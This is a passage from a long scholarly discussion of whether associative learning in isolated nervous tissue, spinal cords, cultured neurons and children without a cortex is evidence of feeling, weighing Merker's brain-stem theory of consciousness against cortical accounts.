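Neurons in this circuit excite one another by releasing glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them, and this excites the receiving cell at once. NMDA receptors pass current only if glutamate binds while the cell is already excited, because otherwise a magnesium ion blocks the channel. They can therefore detect that these two events have happened together.

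On the account that Keifer proposed in 2001 and later extended, the tissue learns in four steps:

1. The train releases glutamate at the auditory synapses on the abducens motor neurons. These synapses have too few working AMPA receptors to make the cells fire.
2. The shock strongly excites the same cells, which unblocks the NMDA receptors while they are still affected by the glutamate.
3. Calcium enters through the open NMDA receptors and starts a series of chemical reactions.
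4. The cells move more AMPA receptors to the auditory synapses. Eventually, the train can make the cells fire without the shock.

Keifer (2001) reported several pieces of evidence for this. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors prevented conditioning. The tissue learned only if the two stimuli were within about a tenth of a second of each other, so even the shortest interval in the later unpaired controls was too long. The better a preparation had learned, the more its abducens nuclei stained for GluR4, a subunit of AMPA receptors. Staining for another subunit, GluR1, and for NMDA receptors did not vary with learning in this way. Keifer and Clark (2003) confirmed that the drug also prevents conditioning in a brain stem without a cerebellum.

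More staining after better learning does not show that the receptors cause the learning. The process also has more stages than Keifer first described. Zheng and Keifer (2009), in *PKA Has a Critical Role in Synaptic Delivery*, found that the enzyme PKA starts a chain of reactions that delivers AMPA receptors with GluR1 and then those with GluR4. The first delivery seems to turn on auditory synapses that had been silent, and receptors with GluR4 later take over. The GluR1 receptors may be there only briefly, which could explain why Keifer had not found more of them in well-trained tissue.

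A mouse experiment provides some independent support for the importance of GluR4. *GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation*, which uses the newer name for GluR4, describes mice that lacked this subunit. They blinked normally at a puff of air but did not learn to blink at a light in ten training sessions. However, the missing subunit weakened signals in the cerebellum, so the experiment does not support the idea that turtles store the association in their motor neurons.

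### Changes in gene activity

Keifer's laboratory has since used the preparation mainly to study genes, often the gene for BDNF, a growth factor that many kinds of learning require. This gene has several starting points, which cells can switch on and off separately. Keifer reports that after 15 minutes of paired stimulation, or about 30 pairs, one starting point becomes much more active and another much less so. The more active one leads cells to produce mature BDNF, which helps to start the signalling behind the learned response.

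Untrained tissue also makes a shortened version of the gene's messenger RNA. Ambigapathy, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of a Functionally Distinct Truncated BDNF mRNA Splice Variant and Protein*, found that conditioning suppresses this version. In the 2017 experiments, its level fell to 8% of the original within 15 minutes. Unpaired stimulation does not suppress it, and neither does bathing the tissue in glutamate or extra potassium, both of which excite neurons generally.

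Zheng, Ambigapathy and Keifer found a similar contrast in the gene's DNA. In untrained tissue, nearly all the sites of one type that they examined carried methyl groups, chemical tags that can affect how a cell uses a gene. Paired stimulation removed most of these tags in 15 minutes, while unpaired stimulation left them largely unchanged.

These measurements are a useful check on the electrical recordings because they do not depend on deciding which bursts count as responses. They confirm that the tissue reacts to the timing of the stimuli as well as their number. They are weaker evidence about how the tissue learns, because nobody knows what the shortened message does in conditioning, and its disappearance might accompany the learning without contributing to it.

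The research has a medical purpose. Mutations in the gene for MeCP2, one of the proteins in these experiments, cause Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder with severe intellectual disability. To find out what the protein does, the researchers soaked tissue for 24 hours in a solution that reduced production of MeCP2, then trained it in the usual way.

Some of the molecular steps of learning in the isolated turtle brain stem also occur in animals that seem to be afraid. Keifer describes experiments in which rats learned to fear a place where they had received shocks. The BDNF gene became more active in the rats' hippocampus, and part of the gene lost methyl groups. Finding these steps in another animal would therefore be good evidence that it can learn, but could not settle whether it feels fear.

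### Learning without consequences

The turtle preparation is the strongest case so far for learning without the relevant awareness. Autistic people can often report their experiences, and decorticate animals keep the brain regions that Merker thinks are sufficient for feeling. The 1995 preparation still included the midbrain, so someone who agrees with Merker might doubt that it lacked feeling. The 1999 block had no midbrain, so people who think feeling needs a cortex and people who think a midbrain is enough can agree that it felt nothing.

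There is little reason to believe that the pons has feelings of its own, or that all living nervous tissue does, though no experiment on the block could rule this out.

The trigeminal nerve carries pain from the face, so a similar shock to it might well hurt a live turtle. In the dish, the shock still produces learning, although the parts of the brain that scientists usually connect with pain are gone. Evidently, a stimulus that is painful in a whole animal can produce learning in a nervous circuit without causing pain.

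However, the tissue's learning is very simple. It forms one association between two electrical stimuli and expresses it through one nerve. By Ng's standard this is hardly plastic behaviour, since the tissue has no other response to choose. It also has no wants that an experimenter could change, as in an outcome devaluation test.

The tissue's responses also don't affect what happens to it. A rabbit can keep the puff of air out of its eye by blinking in time, but the tissue receives the shock whether or not its abducens nerve has fired, so the shock is not a punishment. The preparation refutes the claim that all associative learning requires awareness, but it is much weaker evidence about learning from punishment. A closer comparison would need isolated tissue whose responses could change what happened to it, as in some experiments on spinal cords.

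## Spinal cords, snail ganglia and cultured neurons

The turtle tissue received shocks regardless of what its nerves did. Other researchers have tested whether nervous tissue can learn when its own activity determines what happens to it. They have mainly used the spinal cords of rats and mice, but also nerve cells from a sea snail and neurons grown in a dish.

### Training a leg without a brain

Ng's example of learning without consciousness was a frog's spinal cord separated from the brain. Experiments on rats have provided more detailed evidence. The experimenter cuts a rat's spinal cord at chest level. The part below the cut can no longer exchange signals with the brain, but it still receives sensory signals from the hind legs and moves them, so a shock to a hind leg makes the leg bend.

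Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, trained such rats with a method that Adrian Horridge had used on headless insects. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes the apparatus. A rat lies in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and a wire taped to one paw. If the leg drops far enough for the wire to touch salt water in a dish, a circuit closes and a shock to the shin muscle bends the leg, which lifts the wire out of the water and ends the shock. A yoked rat receives the same shocks as this master rat at the same moments, wherever its own leg is. Over 30 minutes, the master rats held the leg up for longer and longer, while the yoked rats did not.

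Other researchers had reported differences between master and yoked rats decades earlier, but Church and Lerner objected that a machine could produce them without learning. Two mechanical legs that sink slowly and jerk upwards at every shock would show such a difference. The master leg sets off a shock to both legs when it touches the water, so it jerks out immediately. The yoked leg sometimes reaches the water first and stays there until the master leg arrives. The yoked leg therefore spends more time in the water, although neither leg has changed.

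To answer this objection, Grau's group measured how long the leg stayed up each time. For every minute of training, they calculated

average flexion duration = (60 − seconds in the water) / (number of flexions + 1)

A leg that touches the water 29 times in a minute, for 0.08 seconds each time, stays up for an average of 1.9 seconds at a stretch. If it touches the water only five times, the average is 9.9 seconds. A machine that jerks in the same way at every shock would not keep its leg up longer as training went on, but the master rats did. Rats soon stopped responding to weak shocks, and with very strong ones their legs behaved much like the machine's.

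In a second experiment, all the rats received shocks that depended on leg position. The former master rats learned faster than rats with no earlier shocks, so their training had left a memory. The former yoked rats failed to learn, even though they bent the leg more often than any other group and so had many chances to learn what caused the shock.

Later experiments showed that six minutes of uncontrollable shocks, about 180 brief pulses, can prevent learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the other leg or the tail have the same effect, so a tired muscle can't be the cause. The effect does not occur if the experimenter numbs the spinal cord first.

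Psychologists call a similar failure in whole animals learned helplessness, and some regard it as a model of depression. Since rats' spinal cords also fail this way, an animal's failure to avoid shocks it could now control is not by itself evidence of despair. The finding may also matter for patients, because uncontrollable shocks impaired the recovery of walking for more than six weeks in rats with bruised spinal cords, according to *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*.

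The 1998 experiments also tested which part of the shock mattered for learning. When the shock began and ended a tenth of a second late, the rats did not learn. Delaying only the start also disrupted learning, but delaying only the end made no difference. If the rats had been learning to escape the shock, its end should have mattered more. They apparently kept the leg up because lowering it had brought a shock, which is punishment rather than negative reinforcement.

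### The neurons that learn and recall

Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024), in *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, used a similar method to find out which spinal neurons mice need for learning and recall. Aya Takeoka, who led the work, now works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* reports that the master mice learned within 10 minutes to keep a leg up. The next day, the researchers swapped the roles of master and yoked mice. The former masters still held the leg up, although its position no longer affected the shocks.

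The team then tested six strains of mice, disabling a different group of spinal neurons in each. Mice could not learn without certain neurons on the side of the cord nearest the back, in which the gene Ptf1a is active. Silencing these neurons after training did not disturb the memory. Recall required another group, the Renshaw cells, which lie nearer the belly. When the researchers silenced these cells the day after training, the mice behaved as if they had never learned. Exciting the cells instead made the mice get the leg into the safe position 80% faster.

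The Ptf1a neurons seem to help by controlling which sensory signals pass through the cord, so that those about the leg's position stand out. Recordings from awake mice showed a lasting increase in these neurons' activity during learning (Bichara, 2024, *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall*).

RIKEN's summary describes the spinal cord as associating the leg's position with an "unpleasant feeling", but the experiment provides no evidence of a feeling below the cut. Lavaud and colleagues use the more cautious term "sensorimotor adaptation".

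### Whether this is operant conditioning

The rats' learning meets the usual definition of operant conditioning, but Grau's group calls it instrumental rather than operant. They follow the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who distinguished responses that a stimulus triggers from actions that an animal produces on its own. Operant learning in Skinner's sense should be flexible enough that an experimenter can strengthen many different actions with the same reward, or one action with many different rewards. The spinal cord's learning is not this flexible, because the shock itself makes the leg bend and an experimenter cannot use the same shock to teach the leg to stay straight.

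Classical conditioning may even explain what the rats learned. Sensors in the leg signal its position as it falls. For a master rat, the shock always begins at about the same position, so Grau and colleagues propose that the sensation of nearing that position becomes a conditioned stimulus. This sensation would come to trigger the bending that the shock used to trigger, slowing the leg's fall. A yoked rat receives shocks in many different positions, so no position predicts them. On this account, the spinal cord would need no information about what caused the shock. If this is right, the same learning should occur when a therapist or a machine lowers the leg to the position where the shock begins.

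Under this explanation, spinal learning would still be somewhat like ordinary punishment, since conditioned fear can also keep an intact rat away from a place where it has received shocks. Grau and Joynes (2005), in *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*, use spinal learning to question whether learning should be classified by the experimenter's method.

There is also good evidence of ordinary classical conditioning in the spinal cord. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, describe experiments in which weak stimulation of one leg nerve came before strong stimulation of another. Afterwards, the weak stimulation made the leg bend more than in animals that had received the two separately. The reverse order did not have this effect, and the learned response faded when the weak stimulation was given alone.

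Some psychologists deny that this is true associative learning. The weak stimulation already bent the leg slightly before training, so training may have strengthened an existing response instead of forming a new link. Grau and colleagues reply that a rabbit learning to blink at a tone also relies on existing connections in the cerebellum. That is a fair reply, but a tone is a much more arbitrary signal for a blink than a weak shock is for bending a leg.

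The severed cord also shows some effects that psychologists usually explain by attention. It learns less about a stimulus that was often presented alone before training, and less about a weak stimulus trained alongside a stronger one. In *Animal Pain* (2004), the philosopher Colin Allen concludes that these effects do not require conscious attention. Finding them in a whole animal therefore doesn't show that the animal was conscious of the signals.

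### Rewarding a snail's nerve cells

The sea snail *Aplysia* provides a better example of operant learning in Skinner's sense. It feeds with a tongue-like organ that can pull food in or push it out, and two clusters of nerve cells called the buccal ganglia control the movements. When researchers remove these ganglia and keep them alive in a dish, the ganglia still produce the firing patterns that would move the organ, even though, as in the turtle tissue, no muscles are attached.

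Stimulating the nerve from the lips imitates a touch. Stimulating the esophageal nerve, which carries the signal that food has arrived, serves as the reward. In the classical version, the researchers stimulate the lip nerve and then the esophageal nerve. After this pairing, stimulating the lip nerve triggers more ingestion patterns, the ones that would pull food in. In the operant version, they stimulate the esophageal nerve each time the tissue produces an ingestion pattern.

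Brembs, Baxter and Byrne (2004), in *Extending In Vitro Conditioning in Aplysia to Analyze Operant and Classical Processes*, developed a preparation that could be used for both operant and classical training, and tested operant training first. They divided 76 preparations among six groups and trained each preparation for 10 minutes. In three groups, the food signal followed every ingestion pattern. Two groups were yoked controls, and the sixth received stimulation of the lip nerve but no food signal.

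In the five minutes after training, ingestion patterns made up a reliably larger share of all feeding patterns in each rewarded group than in any other group. The total number of patterns did not differ reliably between groups, so the reward had not simply made the tissue more active. The larger share came partly from a decline in other patterns, and the rise in the number of ingestion patterns was not statistically reliable on its own.

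One rewarded group still learned when the food signal came two seconds late, whereas a delay of a tenth of a second prevented learning in the rats' spinal cords. The snail tissue could also produce several patterns without a separate stimulus to trigger each one, although Brembs and colleagues applied weak, constant stimulation to another nerve to make feeding patterns more frequent.

The snail experiment is weaker evidence of learning without feeling than the rat experiment. The rat's spinal cord was disconnected from the brain, but the snail preparation included the cerebral ganglion, the nearest thing the snail has to a brain. Anyone who suspects that a whole *Aplysia* enjoys food could suspect the same of this tissue. Earlier experiments produced operant learning in the buccal ganglia alone, so the learning doesn't require the cerebral ganglion, but nobody knows which of a snail's ganglia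 would matter for feeling.

### Cultured neurons and a simulated game

Neurons grown in a dish have no food nerve or pain nerve, so Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, needed another kind of consequence. They relied on the free energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston, a neuroscientist on the team. According to this theory, a living system tends to act in ways that make its sensations more predictable, so neurons should change their activity if it keeps leading to unpredictable stimulation.

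The team grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. *Playing Brains*, a 2023 paper on the ethics of the work, puts the number at about a million cells per chip. The chip controlled a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. The game worked as follows:

1. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells. The place and rate of the pulses depended on where the ball was.
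2. Activity in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in other parts moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second.
4. If the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

The main experiment compared 399 sessions:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies later in the session? |
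|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse cells | 101 | Yes |
| Living cultures with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| A chip with fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a computer simulation | 38 | No |

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the last 15. The human cultures began worse than the chips without cells, so some of their improvement was only catching up. But in the last 15 minutes both kinds of culture did better than all the controls, which catching up does not explain.

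None of these control groups was a yoked culture, which would have received the same pulses as another culture whatever its own paddle did. In further experiments, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback and found that learning depended on structured feedback that responded to what the cells did. If the unpredictable pulses made misses less frequent, they were punishers by the behavioural definition. The only reason to expect this effect was a theory about prediction, which does not require the pulses to be painful.

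### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues proposed that their cultures meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition is much broader than the capacity to have good or bad experiences. A rat's severed spinal cord would also qualify, since it responds to sensory input and adapts. The experiment provides some evidence of sentience in this broad sense, but it did not test whether anything felt good or bad to the cells.

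Thirty researchers, including Balci and Ben Hamed, objected in the same journal. Their paper, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), discusses why the article met with a widespread negative reaction from scientists as well as enthusiastic coverage. In a comment for the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones welcomed the method but described the results as simple circuit responses, not intelligence in a dish. Kagan's group replied that the field would benefit from agreed definitions. That would help, but most readers who see neurons in a dish called "sentient" in a title will think the neurons can feel, even if the paper defines the word differently.

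Later research has mostly been about how well such tissue learns. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the mouse and human cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns from rewards by trial and error. The cultures improved more than the programs when both had only a short time to play, but a system can learn quickly without feeling anything.

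Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, have trained brain organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells. The organoids learned to balance a simulated pole, and did better when a program chose the training pulses based on past performance than when it chose them at random.

Whether cultured neurons can feel is a more pressing question for organoids than for flat cultures, because organoids are structured more like a brain. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* points out that some organoids made from human cells show electrical activity similar to that recorded from a person's scalp. This is weak evidence of experience, because scalp recordings also show organised activity during dreamless sleep. Having cortical cells is not strong evidence either, because people who think that feeling needs a cortex usually mean one with its normal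 layers and connections to the rest of the brain, which an organoid lacks.

### Whether a spinal cord might feel

The experiment on the rat's spinal cord provides evidence that the turtle tissue did not, because the position of the rat's leg determined whether a shock came. If the cord below the cut feels nothing, then nervous tissue can learn from punishment without suffering. In principle, a physiotherapist could train the leg of a patient with a severed cord in this way, and the patient would report no pain.

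The case shows that a lasting change of posture after shocks does not prove suffering, but it does not show the same for a rat that weighs a shock against food. It is also a reason to be careful with reflexes in whole animals. Allen describes experiments in which a mild shock made intact rats slower to flick their tails away from heat, as if they felt less pain, but quicker to cry out over the same period. The tail flick, a spinal reflex, would have been a misleading guide to what the rats felt.

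Some people would reply that the spinal cord may have feelings of its own. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued this in 1853. When he put acid on the skin of a beheaded frog, it wiped the acid off with the nearest foot, and if he cut off that foot, it eventually used the other one. Pflüger took this flexibility as a sign of consciousness in the cord. The philosopher Hermann Lotze answered that the frog might be using habits it had learned while it still had a brain.

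Modern evidence supports the idea that a brain can leave such traces. Grau and colleagues describe monkeys that earned fruit juice by changing the strength of a spinal reflex, and the change remained after researchers cut the cord above it. But Lotze's answer does not explain the rats' learning, because they learned to hold up the leg after their operation.

The patient's report also cannot show whether the lower cord feels pain, because speech depends on the brain, and a brain with no connection to the lower cord could not report a pain there even if one existed. Allen acknowledges this gap. He assumes that the spinal cord is not conscious, because he does not think its learning is a strong reason to suspect that it is, and he sees no other reason.

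That assumption is reasonable. Someone who attributes feeling to the cord because it learns should say the same of the neurons on Kagan's chip, and perhaps of Ng's chess computer. If they attribute feeling to it because it is made of living nerve cells, they are no longer relying on learning. One can still give the cord a small chance of feeling and treat it with some caution for that reason. But someone who puts that chance at one in ten should accept a nine in ten chance that the cord learned from the shocks without feeling them.

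## Whether children and animals without a cortex can feel

A severed spinal cord probably feels nothing, but a rat without a cortex still has its brain stem, hypothalamus and basal ganglia. If these can feel, a decorticate rat that learns to press a lever for milk may enjoy the milk, in which case it is not learning without feeling. Neither rats nor children born without a cortex can tell us whether they feel anything. But parents have watched some of these children for years, and people read children's faces better than rats' faces, so the children may provide better evidence.

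### Children born with little or no cortex

A child with hydranencephaly is born without most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills their place. One cause is a stroke before birth. According to the case report *Unveiling what is absent within*, the condition occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 births, and most of the children die within weeks or months, although survival past five is becoming more common. In anencephaly, the upper parts of the brain and skull never form, and few babies live longer than a few days.

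Some infants without functioning cerebral hemispheres can learn. In *Associative Learning in Premature Hydranencephalic and Normal Twins* (1980), David Tuber, Gary Berntson and colleagues described a baby with hydranencephaly and the baby's healthy twin. The researchers repeatedly presented one stimulus followed by another. When they then left out the second, both babies' heart rates changed. Excitability alone would not explain a reaction to a missing stimulus, so this is good evidence of learning, though it comes from a single pair of twins. Berntson, Tuber and colleagues reported associative learning in another such infant in *The Decerebrate Human* (1983).

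This was classical conditioning, which decerebrate guinea pigs can also manage, so it reveals little about feeling. Older children provide better evidence. In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children aged 5 to 17 with almost no cortex. The children could tell familiar people from strangers, preferred some music to other music and responded to events with appropriate emotions. Coppola adds in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (2023) that neurologists had predicted a permanent vegetative state for all four. Shewmon and colleagues suspected that such predictions can be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone considers unaware may get little company or stimulation.

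For *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 current and former caregivers of children with hydranencephaly. Not everyone answered every question.

| Question | Answers | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can your child hear? | 95 | 93% |
| Can your child see? | 91 | 31% (a further 39% chose "sometimes") |
| Does your child know you and your immediate family? | 94 | 91% |
| Does your child smile? | 95 | 89% |
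| Does your child feel pain? | 92 | 96% |
| Can your child activate switches purposefully? | 88 | 31% |
| Does your child anticipate events? | 90 | 37% |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt? | 90 | 9% |

Parents may read too much into a child's face, and these parents had volunteered through a support group. But most said their child understood no words and could not make choices, and 13 of 98 described the child's usual mood as irritable. Since the parents did not simply give the most hopeful answers, their reports are fairly good evidence about what the children do.

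The parents' reports are weaker evidence about what the children feel. When Aleman and Merker asked how the child showed pain, 70 of 85 written answers mentioned crying or something like it. The parents had inferred pain from crying, and sceptics dispute that inference. The 9% in the last row is not good evidence against feeling, because most of these children have severe movement disorders and may be unable to reach a sore place.

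In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, the neuroscientist Björn Merker describes children without a cortex who kick hanging trinkets to make a noise or use switches to turn on favourite toys, and who show signs of pleasure when it works. The switch use is the closest thing in the survey to operant conditioning. Merker spent a week with five families and read more than 26,000 messages from parents, saving about 1,200 that he found informative. These observations lack experimental controls. A simple check would be to disconnect the switch for a while and run the toy at the same times as before. If the child had learned that the switch worked the toy, the pressing should decline.

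### The objection about spared tissue

Most of these children have some cortex. Parts of the visual cortex at the back of the brain often survive, as do parts of the underside of the temporal lobes and of the frontal lobes near the midline. All four of the children Shewmon described had some cortex left. In a commentary published with Merker's article, Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees objected that nobody knew how much cortex remained in the children he met, so their behaviour might not come from the brain stem alone.

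Merker replies that the surviving cortex is often scarred or cut off from the thalamus, so it may not work. He also argues that if it were responsible for the children's behaviour, they should see better than they hear, because visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does. But they hear well and see poorly. This second argument is convincing about hearing, since the children evidently respond to voices without an auditory cortex. However, their poor sight may be due to damaged optic nerves, and the comparison does not rule out that some remaining frontal cortex contributes to the pleasure they seem to take in a voice.

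Children with no cortex at all are a better test. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described an anencephalic girl who smiled. After her death he found no nervous tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus had not been working. Coppola describes a three-year-old whose brain scans showed no cortex. Clinicians who had met her told him that she recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and "definitely felt emotions". She seemed to feel pain but could not tell where it was. However, scans can miss a small remnant of cortex, and the clinicians were passing on impressions in conversation, not the results of a systematic test.

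Coppola also mentions an earlier patient who learned from sensory rewards, although doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state. An examination after death found no neocortex in the patient's brain. The patient may have learned without awareness, as the diagnosis implies, or may have been aware without a neocortex, and the learning alone cannot show which.

Doctors have to decide whether to give pain relief before anyone settles whether children without a cortex can feel pain. Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief for such a child, who is crying during a procedure. The pain researcher K. J. S. Anand notes in another commentary that doctors used to operate on newborn babies without adequate anaesthesia, on the theory that their brains were too immature for pain. Withholding pain relief from a child who can suffer is a far worse mistake than giving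 it to one who cannot, so a moderate chance that children without a cortex feel pain is reason enough to give them pain relief.

### Merker's theory

Merker thinks the upper brain stem supports experience and the cortex adds detail to it. By experience he means seeing, hearing or feeling anything at all. He calls knowing that one is having an experience a "luxury" of some large-brained species. If he is right, children without a cortex have sentience without reflective awareness.

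His theory starts from a problem that every moving animal has to solve. A thirsty rat must weigh its thirst against its other needs, pick out something worth approaching, such as a puddle, and choose a movement that will get it there. These decisions depend on one another. The puddle matters only because the rat is thirsty, and whether this puddle is the best choice depends on which way the rat is already running. Merker argues that a brain can decide faster and better if it brings the three kinds of information together in one place. In vertebrates, he proposes, that place is the roof of the midbrain:

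1. The superior colliculus, a layered structure in the midbrain roof, combines sight, hearing and touch into a map of what is where.
2. The basal ganglia send it signals about possible actions.
3. The hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, a region in the middle of the midbrain, send it signals about needs and threats.

The result is a continuously updated model of a body in a world, shaped by what the body needs. Merker's central claim is that to have such a model is to be conscious. His best illustration is breathing. People breathe without noticing until the carbon dioxide in their blood rises too far, and then they feel a panicky need for air. Automatic control is no longer enough at that point, because the person may have to leave a room or pull something from their throat.

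The example fits the theory, but it does not explain why the model should feel like anything. An engineer could build a robot that combined a map, a list of movements and a battery gauge, and few people would conclude that it suffered when its battery ran low.

Merker's evidence begins with the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who reported in 1954 on some 750 operations for epilepsy. Their patients, awake under local anaesthetic, remained conscious and kept talking while the surgeons cut out large pieces of cortex. This shows that a person can lose any one of those pieces and still be conscious, but not that a person could lose all of them.

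Merker also cites absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on. Penfield and Jasper never produced the full electrical pattern of such a seizure by stimulating the cortex, and suspected that the seizures began deeper in the brain. Children with hydranencephaly have absence seizures too, and their parents notice when the child has gone and when the child "is back". Merker considers this weighty evidence that the children are conscious the rest of the time. But the parents are noticing a break in the child's responses, and a seizure would cause much the same break in a child who felt nothing.

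Damage to the brain stem provides stronger support. Coppola reviews studies in which small injuries there put people or animals into a coma, while much larger injuries to the cortex altered experience without abolishing it. Electrical stimulation has also been used to compare the two. In one series of 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients, stimulating the regions that theorists most often connect with consciousness seldom changed what the patients experienced. By contrast, stimulating deeper structures has produced intense pleasure in some patients and severe depression in another. But the brain stem also keeps the cortex awake, so damaging it could cause a coma even if the cortex produces experience. The patients who described pleasure or depression all had a cortex, so their cases don't show that deeper structures can produce feelings without one.

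Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, defend Merker by separating the capacity for experience from its contents. Losing part of the cortex can remove colour or faces from a person's experience, but in their view no part of the cortex is essential to having experiences at all. They also argue that an insect's brain combines information about the insect's surroundings, movements and needs much as a midbrain does, so insects probably have experiences too. Some readers will conclude that people should be kinder to insects, but others will doubt Merker's view because it can be extended to insects.

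### Objections to Merker

The neurophysiologist John Schlag pointed to blindsight. People with blindsight have an intact superior colliculus, which responds to things in the blind part of their visual field. If the colliculus supports experience, it should give them at least some conscious sight.

Merker answers that patients with blindsight may have some visual experience in their blind field. The most studied of these patients, known as GY, had said for years that he was aware of "something" there but that it was not visual. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked him to compare it with moving patterns in his good field, and he found a pattern that matched. Merker suggests that GY had denied seeing anything because he could not see objects. This is a good reason to be careful with blindsight patients' reports. But GY is one man, and he still had the rest of his cortex, including other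 visual areas that might have produced the faint experience.

Watkins and Rees add that the colliculus can be active when people report seeing nothing, and that people can see without much help from it. People clearly see lights that affect only the eye's short-wave cones, which send no signals directly to the colliculus. People with damage to both colliculi are still aware of things. These facts count against giving the colliculus the leading role, but less against the idea that the upper brain stem as a whole supports experience, since Merker's system includes several other structures.

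The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubted that a midbrain alone could produce activity rich enough for consciousness as we know it, in which each moment differs from countless others and yet forms a whole. Merker replied that he was asking whether a lamprey might be conscious, not trying to explain adult human consciousness. He imagined the visual world of a bare midbrain as little more than spots moving on a noisy screen. A creature with such poor vision might still feel intense pain, since pain does not depend on a detailed picture.

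Merker's use of behaviour also has a gap. He grants that a jellyfish steers itself without any experience, and he writes that behaviour can never ultimately separate conscious from unconscious creatures. For him, what matters is whether the creature has the right mechanism. The children's smiles are therefore evidence of consciousness mainly for someone who already accepts that the mechanism is in the brain stem, or who thinks that a human smile is better evidence of experience than a jellyfish's steering. The second view is reasonable because a smile usually goes with a feeling in healthy people, although the people in whom we have checked this all had a cortex.

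In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that the children are awake and responsive but thinks it hard to tell whether they experience anything. He suggests looking at their sleep rather than their smiles. If it had phases like REM sleep, the phase in which most vivid dreams occur, he would count that as evidence that they have experiences. This test is probably too easy to pass, because Michel Jouvet showed around 1960 that the pons generates the basic signs of REM sleep, and that cats show them even with the forebrain disconnected.

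### The case that feeling needs a cortex

The zoologist James Rose argued in *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain* (2002) that fish cannot feel pain because they lack the regions of cortex on which human pain depends. He distinguished pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful events, which needs no awareness. Brian Key similarly argued in *Fish Do Not Feel Pain* (2015) that feelings require nervous tissue with certain kinds of internal structure and connections, and that mammals and birds have such tissue while fish do not. On Key's view, a rat without a cortex should not feel pain.

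The main support for this view comes from people with brain damage. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report that they cannot see, and damage to other areas can take away the ability to see colour or recognise faces. Adults who lose nearly all cortical function usually end up in a vegetative state. Some of them still grimace or cry out when injured, and the usual explanation is that lower parts of the brain produce these reactions without pain.

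Coppola questions the evidence from adults with massive cortical damage. Most of them lost their cortex through poisoning or a lack of oxygen, which also harms deeper structures. He found surprisingly little evidence that losing the cortex alone causes unconsciousness. Losing it late in life may also disable a brain stem that developed depending on it. James Sprague's 1966 experiment on cats suggests how. He removed the visual cortex from one side of the brain, and the cats stopped responding to things on the opposite side. When he damaged the superior colliculus on the uninjured side, they began to respond again. The first operation had apparently left the colliculus on the injured side too inhibited to work, and the second reduced that inhibition. So when a person loses an ability after cortical damage, the cortex may not have been producing it alone.

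Pain has proved hard to tie to particular areas of cortex. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the areas that register touch and pain from his left hand. When they applied a painful laser to the hand, he could not describe the sensation, but he felt something clearly unpleasant somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2016 that a man with extensive damage to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides still found pain distressing. This is surprising because surgeons had relieved other patients' distress by destroying part of the cingulate cortex. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a patient who had lost the insula on both sides. When a neurologist asked what the patient would think if told that their mind belonged to someone else, the patient asked when the brain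 transplant had taken place.

Key could answer that pain arises from many areas of cortex working together, so losing any one area does not abolish it. The evidence from these patients cannot refute that view, but it makes it harder to say which part of the cortex an animal would need to feel pain.

Findings in adult humans also may not apply to other animals. A person who loses the whole cortex is helpless, whereas a decorticate rat can walk, mate and learn to work for food. Monkeys seem to fall in between. Coppola describes experiments from 1914 in which seven monkeys lived for more than a day after losing the cortex, but only one recovered well. Researchers later removed the neocortex from two adult macaques, and one of them could stand up and walk without help. The human cortex may have taken over more of the brain stem's functions than the rat cortex has. If so, the cortex could be essential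 to feeling in people but not in rats.

### Reactions that look like feeling

Much of the case for feeling in decorticate animals depends on how emotional they look, but some animals with even less brain look emotional too. In 1904 Robert Woodworth and Charles Sherrington described decerebrate cats that turned their heads, snarled, cried out and drew back their lips when the researchers stimulated a sensory nerve. Sherrington called these reactions "pseudaffective" because he believed they imitated an emotion the cats did not feel.

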